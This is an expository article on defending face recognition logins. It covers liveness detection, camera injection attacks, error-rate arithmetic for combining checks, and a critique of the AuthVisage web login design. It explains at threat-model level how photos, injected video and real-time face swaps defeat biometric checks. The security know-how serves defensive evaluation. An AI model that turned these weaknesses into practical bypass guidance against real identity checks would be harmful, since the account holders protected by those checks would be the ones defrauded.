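# Layered protection of face recognition services: liveness detection, capture-integrity checks and system safeguards

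## How a face recognition service is attacked and how its protections combine

A face recognition service checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing a new image of their face with one stored earlier. Banks use these services to open accounts and approve payments, phone makers use them to unlock phones, and governments use them at borders and for online access to public services. The comparison can run on the device itself or on a remote server. The app, website or device that requested it then receives a decision to accept or reject the person.

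Research on automatic face recognition began in the 1960s, and for most of the time since, researchers have worked on telling people apart accurately despite bad light, odd angles or low resolution. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, observe that security against deliberate attack received much less study until recently. It needs study because a face, unlike a password, is not secret. A face login has to work even when the attacker has an excellent picture of the face, and social media supply such pictures of a great many people. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, quotes a line the security researcher Dorothy Denning wrote in 2001: "It Is 'Liveness', Not Secrecy, That Counts." Schuckers accordingly holds that a system needs to establish both whether the sample matches the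 stored reference and whether it came from a live person.

An attacker can also send a remote service an image that never came from a camera, or tamper with the software and stored data that turn the image into a decision. Services therefore combine several protections. How much the combination reduces successful attacks depends on which attacks each protection can stop, how often it errs, and whether the protections tend to err in the same cases.

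### One login, from the camera to the decision

Suppose a customer approves a bank payment by looking into a phone. The camera turns light into an image signal. The phone's operating system passes the signal to the bank's app, which sends images over the network to a server. There, one program checks whether the images show a live person. Another, the feature extractor, converts the face into a list of numbers. A third, the matcher, compares that list with the customer's template, the numerical description the bank stored when the customer enrolled. If their similarity clears a threshold, the server reports a match and the payment goes through.

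An attack can enter at every one of these steps. Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, drew the map from which later work descends. They used fingerprint systems as their illustration but meant the analysis to extend to other biometrics. *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014) lists their eight attack points in the order in which the data flow:

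1. the sensor;
2. the channel from the sensor to the feature extractor;
3. the feature extractor;
4. the channel from the feature extractor to the matcher;
5. the matcher;
6. the database of templates;
7. the channel from the database to the matcher;
8. the channel from the matcher to the application that requested the check.

In the bank example, point 1 is in front of the lens. Point 2 covers the phone's operating system, the app and the network, because the server extracts the features. Points 3 to 7 are inside the bank, and point 8 is the reply. If the phone extracted the features instead, the network would be at point 4. If the phone did everything locally, all eight points would be on the phone.

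*Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022) groups the eight attack points into direct attacks, which happen at the sensor, and indirect attacks, which cover the other seven. A direct attack requires no knowledge of the matching algorithm or the data format, while an indirect attack requires some, and usually physical access to a component as well. This division suits a wall-mounted fingerprint reader, where the owner of the door also owns the wiring, but it suits remote login badly because the attacker owns the phone or computer in which point 2 begins.

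*Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that operating systems and ordinary software cannot verify that a camera is real, so someone who controls the device can substitute software for it. An encrypted connection then delivers the false images to the server unaltered. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this injection attack. In the simpler form, the substitute camera plays prepared images or video of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the impostor while software puts the victim's face over theirs as they move. In both forms, the false face never appears in front of the camera that the service is meant to use. Injection is harder on a phone than on a computer but still possible, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international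 standard.

Xu and colleagues, who work at Amazon's cloud division, also rated the likelihood of presentation attacks and injected deepfakes as high, of injected replays of genuine footage as medium, and of attacks that override the processing software or its results as low, because those require access to the application or the server. These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents, but they fit the expectation that attackers prefer the points they can reach from home.

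Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *Impersonation Attacks on Biometric Recognition Systems*, describes two further attacks that go through the template store. In morphing, the attacker gets a blended face enrolled so that one stored reference matches two people. In reconstruction, the attacker rebuilds a face from a stolen template. Researchers have recovered usable samples from unprotected templates, although engineers commonly believed that templates revealed nothing about the face behind them. A reconstructed face can then be used in a presentation or injection attack, so a leak at point 6 can supply the material for an attack at point 1 or 2. In one of her case studies on faces, the reconstruction attack succeeded using only the matcher's similarity scores, which is a good reason for a service to return only a yes or no.

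### What each kind of protection covers

The protections fall into three kinds, and each kind looks after a different stretch of the route.

Presentation-attack detection (PAD) checks whether the camera is capturing a live person and not a photo, a screen or a mask. Passive checks analyze only the image. Active checks require the user to do something, such as turn their head. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) lists signs of life in the framework part of its standard ISO/IEC 30107, including the way skin absorbs light, the pulse, and a voluntary response to a cue. ISO treats liveness detection as a subset of PAD, but the industry uses the two terms interchangeably.

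The ISO 30107 series covers only attack point 1, where someone presents a false face to a sensor "that is operating properly". Once an attacker has replaced the signal, PAD analyses an image of the attacker's choosing. It may still catch a clumsy deepfake, but it has little to detect in an unaltered recording of the real customer, which, as Xu and colleagues point out, contains no synthesis artefacts. Active checks help because an old recording is unlikely to show the right head movement at the right moment. ISO's injection draft advises having the server choose the requests at random from a large set, so that nobody can prepare the responses in advance, and gives an example with more than a hundred possible orders. However, a live face swap does follow instructions. The draft relies on such swaps showing visible defects, but Biometric Update's trade article *Injection attack detection critical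 to digital security yet often misunderstood* reports that these are becoming harder to spot as the fakes improve.

Capture integrity is the assurance that an image came unaltered from a genuine camera, in an untampered app on an untampered device. It covers at least the part of attack point 2 inside the user's device. One way to get it is injection-attack detection, which looks for evidence of a replaced or altered signal, such as signs that the camera is software or that the phone is being emulated on a computer. Another is attestation, a cryptographic statement about the state of the device, app or sensor, backed by the device or its maker. ISO's draft separates defences against the method of injection from defences against the injected content and recommends running both, so that an attacker needs both a way to inject the content and a convincing fake. Defences against the method usually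 rely on cryptography because, according to the draft, an application cannot otherwise be sure its data came from the trusted camera.

Capture-integrity checks do not detect a printed photo held up to an untampered phone. The attestation is accurate because the camera is real, the app is intact, and the image reached the server unaltered.

System protections are the safeguards outside the image analysis. They include encrypted transport, session binding (which ties a capture to one particular login, so a copy of an earlier exchange cannot be reused), isolated processing, access control on the template store, and logging. They cover points 3 to 8 and the network portion of point 2. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues class the defences needed at these points as "classical" cybersecurity and leave them to that field. Even flawless encryption and access control will not stop a false face that entered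 at the camera from reaching the matcher.

| Where the attack enters | What the attacker does | PAD | Capture integrity | System protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the lens | Shows a photo, screen or mask | Covers it | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Between the camera and the app | Replaces the camera's signal | Helps if the fake has flaws or fails a request to move | Covers it | Little help |
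| On the network | Alters or replays data in transit | No help, or only by chance | Helps if the device signs the image | Cover it |
| Feature extractor or matcher | Overrides the software | Cannot detect it | Helps only where the software runs on the user's device | Cover it |
| Template store | Steals or swaps a template | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cover it |
| Final decision | Overrides the result | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | Cover it |

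The standards divide the subject in much the same way, and each excludes areas that others cover. ISO/IEC 30107 excludes tampering with the sensor or its connections. *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a specification published by the European standards body CEN in November 2024, covers injection but excludes presentation-attack testing and the evaluation of cryptographic hardware. ISO (2025), a general standard for the security evaluation of biometric systems, excludes requirements on databases and communication channels. Even Xu and colleagues, who map the full route, assume a well-protected server and study only what arrives from the device. A vendor can therefore have good results from each of these evaluations and still have no measurement of a whole login under attack. ISO published the first edition of its standard for testing presentation-attack detection in 2017, while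 Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the international standard on injection testing.

### Counting the errors

Every check makes two kinds of mistake, and a published error rate means little unless the reader knows which kind it describes. ID R&D, which sells passive liveness software, gives an example with made-up but plausible counts, in which a laboratory runs 1,000 presentation attacks and 10,000 genuine captures through a PAD check followed by a matcher.

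The PAD check wrongly passes 4 of the 1,000 attacks, so its attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is 0.4%. It also wrongly flags 420 of the 10,000 genuine users as attackers, so its bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is 4.2%. Of the 4 attacks that pass PAD, 3 also match the victim's template. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attempts that the whole system accepts, PAD and matching together, which here is 3 of 1,000, or 0.3%.

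Of 10,000 genuine users, the PAD check rejects 420 and the matcher rejects 5 more, so the whole system rejects 425. ID R&D has a commercial reason to emphasize this, because it argues that passive checks annoy fewer people than active ones. Still, these rejections may tempt a service owner to loosen PAD. IAPAR is the figure closest to what the owner wants to know, because an attack that passes PAD but fails to match does no harm. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, also tests matching and PAD together, as its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sets out, and certification schemes limit rates of this sort.

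Researchers often average APCER and BPCER into a single figure, the average classification error rate (ACER). In the example, ACER is (0.4% + 4.2%)/2 = 2.3%. A check with the two figures swapped, missing 4.2% of attacks and flagging 0.4% of users, would also score 2.3% but let through about ten times as many attacks. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), on iris recognition, notes that ISO has deprecated ACER but that researchers still commonly report it to compare their results with earlier work.

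Averages can also hide a weakness to one type of attack. The testing and reporting part of ISO/IEC 30107 (ISO, 2023) defines APCER separately for each type, where a type is all fakes made by one production method. In its example, ten types are each presented 100 times. One system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Another catches 85% of every type. In a security analysis, ISO ranks the 90% system lower because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. The ranking would reverse if something else kept attackers from using that type. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) addresses the same concern by computing ACER from the worst type's APCER instead of the pooled figure. If the 90% system also flagged 4.2% of genuine users, its ACER would be 7.1%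 with the pooled figure and 52.1% with the worst type's.

ISO cautions that any measured rate has limits, because no laboratory can assemble a representative sample of fakes that nobody has invented yet, a more skilled tester may succeed more often with the same materials, and results from one set of fakes do not carry over to another. Academic benchmarks support this caution. In results tabulated by Xu and colleagues, PatchNet, a detector from 2022, made no errors in one test on the image collection it had been trained on. When it was trained on some collections and tested on a different one, the mean of its false acceptance and false rejection rates was 10.9%.

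### Two rules for combining checks

A service that runs two liveness checks, as the web login service AuthVisage does, needs a rule for combining their results. The theory comes from combining biometric tests such as face and fingerprint, and the same arithmetic applies to liveness checks. *Biometric decision landscapes* (Daugman, 2000) examines the consequences of using more than one test, and *Combining Multiple Biometrics* describes the two options. The system can require a person to pass both tests, or it can accept anyone who passes at least one.

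Let the two checks miss attacks with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and wrongly reject genuine users with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and suppose for now that their errors are independent.

Under the all-must-pass rule, an attack succeeds only if both checks miss it, which happens with probability $p_1 p_2$. A genuine user gets in only if neither check errs, so the service rejects a share $1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)$ of genuine users. Under the any-may-pass rule, an attack fails only if both checks catch it, so attacks succeed with probability $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The service rejects a genuine user only if both checks err, which happens with probability $q_1 q_2$.

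If each of two checks misses 10% of attacks and wrongly rejects 3% of users, requiring both to pass lets through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks and rejects 1 − 0.97² = 5.9% of users. Requiring only one to pass lets through 1 − 0.9² = 19% of attacks and rejects 0.03² = 0.09% of users. Compared with a single check, the first rule cuts successful attacks tenfold but roughly doubles wrongful rejections. The second nearly eliminates wrongful rejections but nearly doubles successful attacks.

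Services often apply an any-may-pass rule without calling it one, by letting customers who fail the face check use another route. The miss rate of that route adds almost in full to the total miss rate. An all-must-pass rule rejects more genuine users as checks are added. Five independent checks that each reject 3% of genuine users would together reject 14%.

The drop from 10% to 1% overstates the benefit of combining checks, because a single check tightened until it also rejected 5.9% of users would miss fewer than 10% of attacks. A fair comparison holds one error rate fixed and compares the other. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, did this for matching in an early study of three face and three fingerprint systems. It combined similarity scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, and adding a face to one fingerprint cut false rejections by 64 to 85% while the false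 accept rate stayed at 0.0001. Those gains are large partly because face and fingerprint scores are nearly independent. Two liveness checks that examine the same video may have less independent scores, so combining them may help less.

### When checks fail together

To see what dependence does, give each check a variable that equals 1 when it misses an attack and 0 when it catches it. The variables have means $p_1$ and $p_2$ and variances $p_1(1-p_1)$ and $p_2(1-p_2)$. Their correlation $r$ is the amount by which the probability of a joint miss exceeds $p_1p_2$, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

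$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$ the square root is 0.09. At $r = 0.5$ the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%, more than five times the 1% for independent checks. The same formula applies to wrongful rejections, with $q$ in place of $p$. The table assumes that both kinds of error have the same correlation, which may not be true in practice.

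| Correlation between the checks | All-must-pass: attacks accepted | All-must-pass: users rejected | Any-may-pass: attacks accepted | Any-may-pass: users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.9% | 19% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10% | 3% |

As the correlation rises, the performance of both rules approaches that of a single check. At $r = 1$, the second check always gives the same result as the first, so the service gains nothing by running it.

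ISO's example with ten attack types shows where such a correlation can come from. A system that detects nine types and misses the tenth has an overall miss rate of exactly 10%. The joint miss rate of two such checks under the all-must-pass rule depends on which type each one misses. If both miss the same type, every attack of that type passes both, so the joint miss rate is 10% and $r = 1$. If they miss different types, at least one check catches each attack, so the joint miss rate is zero and $r$ is about −0.11. Each check has the same error rate on its own in both cases, so measuring how well the pair performs requires running both against the same attacks and counting the joint misses.

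Detectors trained on the same public collections of photos and screen replays could easily miss the same attacks. A check on the image and a check on the device's software use different evidence, so they are less likely to fail together. Some dependence is still likely, because attackers skilled enough to defeat the software check probably also use better fakes.

### The weakest path

All of these percentages describe attacks drawn at random from some mixture, but a real attacker chooses which attack to use. An attack path is one route to a false acceptance, together with the checks along it. For a service facing a competent attacker, the path that matters is the one most likely to succeed.

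The following numbers are invented. A service has a PAD check and a camera check, and requires a login to pass both. PAD misses 2% of presentation attacks. The camera check has no bearing on these, since the camera is genuine, so an attacker with a photo or mask succeeds 2% of the time. PAD does much worse against injected video and misses 40% of it, while the camera check misses 10%. If the two fail independently, injection succeeds 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of the time. (Every fake that passes is assumed to match the victim's template.)

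The attacker's best path is injection, which succeeds 4% of the time. Suppose the service buys a better PAD check that misses only 0.2% of photos and masks but is no better on injected video. Its laboratory results improve tenfold, yet injection still succeeds 4% of the time. Halving the camera check's miss rate to 5% would have cut that rate to 2%. These figures assume that the two checks miss injected video independently. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the original 4% becomes 8.4%.

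Xu and colleagues borrow Liebig's law of the minimum from agriculture to argue that a system is only as secure as its most vulnerable module. In a comment to NIST on draft identity guidelines, Meier, of the liveness vendor FaceTec, argued that attackers who find a way past PAD will keep using it, so the share of attacks accepted rises over time. FaceTec was asking NIST to require tests of the kind its industry passes, and the size of the effect is unknown. Still, a rise seems likely, because criminals repeat an attack that worked, whereas a laboratory presents each type a fixed number of times.

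Attackers can also repeat an attack against the same account. Ten independent tries, each with a 4% chance of success, give a 34% chance of at least one success. A limit on attempts, which is a system protection, lowers the odds on every path that goes through the login, whereas a better detector for one type of fake helps only against that type. The limit has no effect on paths that avoid the login. The PAD check, the camera check and the attempt limit do not stop an attacker who can swap templates in the store, so the 2% and 4% figures do not apply to that attack.

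Success rates also leave out the effort and money an attack takes. ISO's testing standard accounts for these with attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation. It rates a system by the most successful type of attack within a given attack potential. A mask that works half the time but takes a specialist weeks to make may be less of a threat to a payment app than a video that works one time in twenty-five and can be sent again for free.

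## AuthVisage: a web login service with two liveness checks

AuthVisage lets a website offer a "Continue with Face" button, much as other sites offer a login through Google or Apple. In *Trustworthy Face Recognition as a Service*, Kira, Alajamy, Soliman and colleagues (2025) at Innopolis University in Russia describe the whole service, from the button to the database, and propose it for banking, online government services, health records and remote exams. Their main security claim is that two liveness checks in sequence stop both crude and sophisticated attacks. The first check is passive and examines a single image. The second asks the user to move, and it runs only when the first raises doubts. An attack that fools the first check therefore never faces the second, so the two together protect less well than the researchers claim.

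### From the button to the token

A website that uses AuthVisage installs its software development kit (SDK), a small JavaScript library, and never handles the user's face data itself. When the user clicks the login button, the SDK creates a random secret, keeps it in the browser, and sends the browser to a page hosted by AuthVisage. The page's address contains a short-lived session identifier and a scrambled form of the secret.

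The AuthVisage page opens the camera. MediaPipe, Google's software for locating facial features, runs in the browser and checks that the face is large enough and points forward. Only frames that meet these conditions go to the server, where a face detector crops the face and the passive liveness check scores it. If the score is good, the crop goes straight to the matcher. If the score is doubtful or bad, the active check runs first.

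The matcher uses FaceNet, a neural network that reduces the crop to 128 numbers. It compares them with the user's template by cosine similarity, which approaches 1 when two images show the same person. The operator sets the threshold for a match. The platform also checks that the user has agreed to log in to this site. If everything succeeds, the server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The SDK exchanges the code and the original secret for a token that only logs the user in to that site. If anything fails, the server refuses the login and records the attempt.

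The passive check is a network called DeepPixBiS. George and Marcel (2019), in *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, built it by taking the first eight layers of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and adding a layer that outputs a 14 × 14 map. Each of the 196 values lies between 0 and 1 and describes one patch of the face. During training, every patch of a genuine face carries the label 1 and every patch of a printed photo or screen carries the label 0. Some rival methods trained a network to estimate the depth of the face, since a photo is flat. George and Marcel considered that a detour, because the check only has to tell real from fake. Their training error is

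$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}},$$

where the first term averages the error over the 196 patches and the second measures the error of a single verdict on the whole image. At login only the map matters, and its mean is the liveness score.

For the active check, the server picks a random sequence of head turns, such as right then left. The user's head must reach every target angle within a time limit, or the login ends. Kira and colleagues also mention blinking, smiling and following an icon with the eyes as part of the design, but the implementation they describe uses head turns.

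Besides its liveness checks, AuthVisage has ordinary system protections. It encrypts all traffic and the face templates in its database. Row-level rules make the database check each request against the owner of each record, so one client organization cannot read another's user records. Administrators do not see raw images. These measures address eavesdropping and template theft. Kira and colleagues also count storing mostly templates instead of photographs as a safeguard, though a stolen template can still reveal the face.

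### A second chance for attackers

Kira and colleagues write that when the passive result is "uncertain or negative", the system "does not immediately reject the login" but moves on to the head turns. Under this any-may-pass rule, a user needs to pass only one of the two checks.

Let $p_1$ be the share of attacks that the passive check misses, and let $c$ be the share of the attacks it catches that then pass the active check. The share of attacks that pass liveness is

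$$p_1 + (1-p_1)\,c.$$

This rate can never be smaller than $p_1$, so with the passive threshold fixed, adding the active check in this position can only let more attacks in. If the passive check misses 1% of attacks and the active check 10%, then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.9% of attacks pass liveness, against 1% with the passive check alone. Correlation between the two checks barely changes this, because the total lies between 10% and 11% however much their misses overlap.

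The table also gives illustrative figures for genuine users, assuming each check wrongly rejects 5% of them and errors are independent. The last row describes a variant that rejects obvious fakes outright and uses the head-turn check only in doubtful cases. It assumes the passive check classifies 90% of attacks and 1% of genuine users as clearly fake, and 9% of attacks and 4% of genuine users as doubtful.

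| Rule | Attacks that pass liveness | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passive check only | 1% | 5% |
| Either check is enough (AuthVisage) | 10.9% | 0.25% |
| Both checks required | 0.1% | 9.75% |
| Obvious fakes rejected, doubtful cases get head turns | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The main benefit of the design is that wrongful rejections fall from 5% to 0.25%. The designers give a similar reason for it. They argue that asking for a movement at every login would annoy people as much as a CAPTCHA each time, so only suspicious logins should require the extra step. Most users would never notice a liveness check.

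Because flagged users get a second chance, the operator can set a much stricter passive threshold, which is a better argument for the rule than reduced friction. Suppose a stricter setting misses only 0.2% of attacks but flags 20% of genuine users, and the active check rejects one in twenty of those users. Wrongful rejections are then 1%, well below the 5% for the passive check alone at its looser setting. But if the active check misses 10% of attacks, 10.2% of attacks still pass, because nearly all of them now go to the weaker check. If the active check missed only 0.1%, the total would be 0.3%, and the service would have fewer wrongful rejections and fewer missed attacks than the passive check alone at the looser setting. So the design works when the active check is much stronger than the passive one. That may well be true against a printed photo, which cannot turn its head, but it may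 not be against a face swap that follows the attacker's own movements.

Kira and colleagues mention that a "known high-risk scenario" can also trigger the head turns, but they do not explain how the service would recognize one. For logins in that scenario, a user would have to pass both checks, as in the third row.

AuthVisage tells a rejected user whether the face match or the liveness check failed, and often offers another try. This helps customers, but it also helps attackers. The published design includes no limit on attempts, and at a 10.9% chance per try, ten independent tries would give an attacker a 68% chance of passing the liveness check at least once.

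### Where the 0.4 comes from

Kira and colleagues report a security measurement only for the passive check, DeepPixBiS. They give it an average classification error rate (ACER) of 0.4 on OULU-NPU, a public collection of 4,950 videos of genuine faces, printed photos and screen replays, recorded on six phone models. They conclude that it improves on the previous best methods and rejected no genuine users.

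OULU-NPU has four test protocols that differ greatly in difficulty, and the AuthVisage paper does not specify which one its figures are for. The figures match those that George and Marcel obtained on Protocol 1, where the detector has trained on the same phones and the same kinds of fake, and only the capture conditions change. The harder protocols gave much higher error rates. The table gives the missed-attack rate for prints or screen replays, whichever is higher, and its last column gives the lowest ACER among the other methods in George and Marcel's comparison.

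| OULU-NPU protocol | What differs from the training data | Attacks missed | Genuine users flagged | ACER | Best rival's ACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capture conditions, such as lighting | 0.83% | 0% | 0.42% | 1.6% |
| 2 | Printer or screen behind the fake | 11.39% | 0.56% | 5.97% | 2.5% |
| 3 | Phone that films the face | 11.67% | 10.56% | 11.11% | 2.9% |
| 4 | All of these together | 36.67% | 13.33% | 25.0% | 9.5% |

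DeepPixBiS ranked first on Protocol 1 but behind older methods on the other three. The later protocols are closer to real use for a web login, because customers use many kinds of phone and laptop cameras and attackers choose their own printers and screens. Even Protocol 4 covers only photo and replay attacks, not masks or deepfakes.

George and Marcel also trained the detector on one collection and tested it on another. When it was trained on OULU-NPU and tested on Replay-Mobile, the mean of its false acceptance and false rejection rates was 12.4%. When it was trained on Replay-Mobile and tested on OULU-NPU, the mean was 22.7%, although the same model had made no errors on Replay-Mobile. They wrote that performance across collections was "far from perfect" and suggested adding other features.

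AuthVisage differs from the tested version in ways that could make it worse. It scores one frame, whereas George and Marcel averaged the scores of 20 frames from each video, and it converts the network to a lower numerical precision to save space. But it trains on both collections, which may help. Kira and colleagues do not make clear whether their 0.4 comes from a new test of the converted model or from the 2019 paper.

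Because the passive check comes first, a print that passes it never triggers the head turns, which a print could not perform. If the Protocol 4 error rate carried over, more than a third of the harder type of fake, which was usually the print, would go to the matcher without any request to move.

Xu and colleagues judge that passive single-image detectors suit only low-value transactions on a trusted and secured sensor, because these detectors look for flaws in the picture and do not verify that a person is taking part. Online banking through a customer's own browser meets neither condition.

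### A load test without the face model

The rest of the evaluation concerns software quality. The automated tests execute 91% of the SDK's statements and 99% of the server's, but this coverage doesn't show that the code resists attacks. Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, gave most pages 96 to 100 out of 100, though some scored below 80 for accessibility.

The load tests simulated ten patterns of traffic on an ordinary laptop. The service handled 276 requests a second without errors and completed 18,374 simulated logins, and 95% of requests took no more than 1.51 milliseconds. Kira and colleagues present this as evidence that the platform will scale, though they acknowledge that the laptop tests were meant to verify program logic and internal routing and do not show production performance. They also report that the liveness model processes about 5 frames a second on a commodity graphics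 processor, or 200 milliseconds per frame, so at least 95% of the timed requests cannot have included the model. At that speed, 276 requests a second with one face image each would need about 55 such processors. The tests do not show how many real logins the service could process, since the face model is likely to be the slowest part.

The evaluation did not test attacks on the complete service. It reports no rate of accepted impostors for liveness and matching together, and no error rate for the head turns, on which the claim about sophisticated attacks depends. It also does not report what share of genuine users the passive check sends to the active one, so the benefit to users is unmeasured. Kira and colleagues say they tested people of varied skin tones and backgrounds, but they give no separate rates for each group.

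The AuthVisage paper also weakens its own case for the active check. It argues that a deepfake would struggle with an unexpected head turn, but later warns that modern deepfakes preserve blinking, head movement and changes of expression, which makes them increasingly difficult for conventional liveness checks to detect.

### What the one-time code protects

The exchange at the end of the login is the most carefully built part of AuthVisage. It uses OAuth, the standard that lets one website confirm a user's identity to another, with an extension called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) defines PKCE to prevent an attack that criminals had already used, in which a malicious app on the victim's phone intercepts the returning one-time code and redeems it before the legitimate app can.

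PKCE makes the stolen code worthless. At the start of each login the SDK creates a long random string, the verifier, and sends the server only a value computed from it, the challenge. In the recommended version,

$$\text{challenge} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{verifier}),$$

written out in a form that web addresses can carry. SHA-256 is a one-way function, so someone who reads the challenge cannot recover the verifier. The server stores the challenge with the one-time code. To redeem the code, the SDK must send the verifier, and the server recomputes the challenge and compares. A thief who has the code but not the verifier gets nothing.

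This matches *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, which requires PKCE for apps and web pages that cannot keep a permanent secret and calls for each challenge to be tied to one transaction and one browser. The document discourages the older method of sending the token itself in the web address. AuthVisage also gives each login a session identifier that ties the request to one capture session on the server. According to AuthVisage's SDK documentation, the library also rejects any reply whose "state" value fails validation, which defends against hostile pages that interfere with a user's login.

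These OAuth protections do not check whose face is presented to the camera. An impostor starts the login in their own browser, where the SDK creates the verifier, and the server stores the challenge. The impostor then presents a false face. If the face passes, the code returns to the same browser and the exchange correctly succeeds, because no one stole anything in transit. Lodderstedt and colleagues consider attackers who run hostile websites, control the network, read messages or obtain tokens. The login service has to determine whether the person at the camera is the account holder, and OAuth relies on its answer.

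Kira and colleagues call their capture page a "trusted first-party context". Users can trust it in the sense that the shop or bank they are logging in to never receives their face data, but the server cannot trust it, because the page runs in a browser controlled by whoever is logging in. The checks on face size and position also run in the browser, and they only select usable frames. The published design contains no injection-attack detection, no attestation, and no test of whether the camera is a physical device. The session identifier links a set of images to a login but does not show that they came from a physical camera.

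### Head turns and live face swaps

AuthVisage does not protect the camera signal, so it relies on its liveness checks to stop injected video. The passive model was trained only on photos and screen replays, so the defence against a live face swap depends on whether the swapped face can turn when asked.

Services faced the same problem before face swaps could run well in real time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested commercial liveness services from Chinese cloud vendors using deepfakes made from a single photo of each target. Two of the services asked for actions such as blinking or turning the head. On one, the best method passed liveness up to 97% of the time and the whole process, including the face match, up to 80% of the time. The other also ran a deepfake detector, which the same method evaded every time. Li and colleagues called the gain from random action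 sequences marginal, and longer sequences did not help. Their explanation for a related failure also applies here. A separate test of whether the user followed instructions adds very little unless it is tied to a test of whether the face is real.

Several recent papers treat it as settled that deepfakes can defeat active liveness detection. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, states that face swaps that preserve the attacker's pose neutralize it. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) assumes, in a threat model for remote customer identification, that a deepfake can reproduce any requested movement in real time. Neither statement is a test result. In a small experiment in *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), face-swap videos passed a check for blinking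 and eye movement but failed a test of the camera's characteristic noise pattern. The researchers wrote the liveness check themselves, and it decided after ten frames, so the result shows how weak a simple blink detector is but is little evidence about commercial products.

The most direct evidence comes from *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (October 2026), for which Firc, Drtil and colleagues recorded six volunteers in 108 live sessions. Of these, 36 were genuine, and in the other 72 the volunteer used one of two publicly available real-time face-swap programs to appear as someone else. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then received five to nine random requests to turn or lean the head, change expression, cover part of the face with a hand, or combine two of these.

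Swaps could complete the requests. The researchers discarded sessions that timed out, so all 72 attacks in their data completed the sequence. They did not record how many sessions they discarded, so the share of swaps that a movement check alone would stop is unknown. Based on their results and earlier work, they conclude that movement checks alone are insufficient.

Instead, the requests helped because movement makes the swap's flaws easier to see. Firc and colleagues ran a deepfake detector, which had not been trained on either program's output, over the frames from each part of the session. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 over the requested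 movements. Some of that gain may come from having more footage, since the still part was a single short segment and the active part had at least five. A still recording as long as the active part would have separated the effect of movement from that of extra footage.

The kind of movement also seemed to matter. Head movements raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.927 for one program and from 0.910 to 0.943 for the other, though with six volunteers neither gain is statistically reliable. Changes of expression made little difference. Covering the face with a hand lowered the AUC against the second program from 0.910 to 0.840, possibly because the researchers had switched on an option that keeps objects in front of the face intact. Requests that expose current face swaps may therefore become less effective as the programs improve.

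Head turns seem a reasonable choice for AuthVisage because a face swap is most likely to show while the head is turning, but the published design does not check those frames for signs of a swap. It scores one image before the movement starts and then checks only the angles and the time. Firc and colleagues also track whether the face belongs to the same person throughout the session. Kira and colleagues describe no such check and do not say which frame goes to the matcher.

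Suppose the passive check misses 40% of injected video, the invented figure from the previous section, and 90% of the swaps it catches can follow a head-turn request. The formula then gives a liveness pass rate of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94% for injected swaps. The time limit helps somewhat, because swaps respond more slowly. In the Brno experiment, the median response took 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions and 4.0 and 3.6 seconds with the two programs. But the distributions overlap heavily, and response time alone gave an AUC of only 0.732 per session. A limit tight enough to stop most swaps would also stop many genuine users who respond slowly.

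Unlike AuthVisage, Firc and colleagues' own system requires the user to complete every request in time, and one confident detection of a fake ends the session for good. It let through 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be close to 10%, and the discarded time-outs make both figures harder to interpret. The sequence is also slow, since the typical six requests take nearly 19 seconds at 3.1 seconds per response, plus the time spent holding each pose.

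That is the friction AuthVisage tries to avoid, and few people would accept it for a routine login. A service could reserve it for large payments or new devices and keep the single-image check for everything else. When AuthVisage already asks users to turn their heads, it could also run the passive model on the frames of the turn and reject the login if those frames looked false. This would require no extra effort from users and would remove much of an attacker's second chance. It would not affect swaps that pass on the first image, since the service never asks for a head turn in those cases.

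## NIST's test of combined liveness detectors

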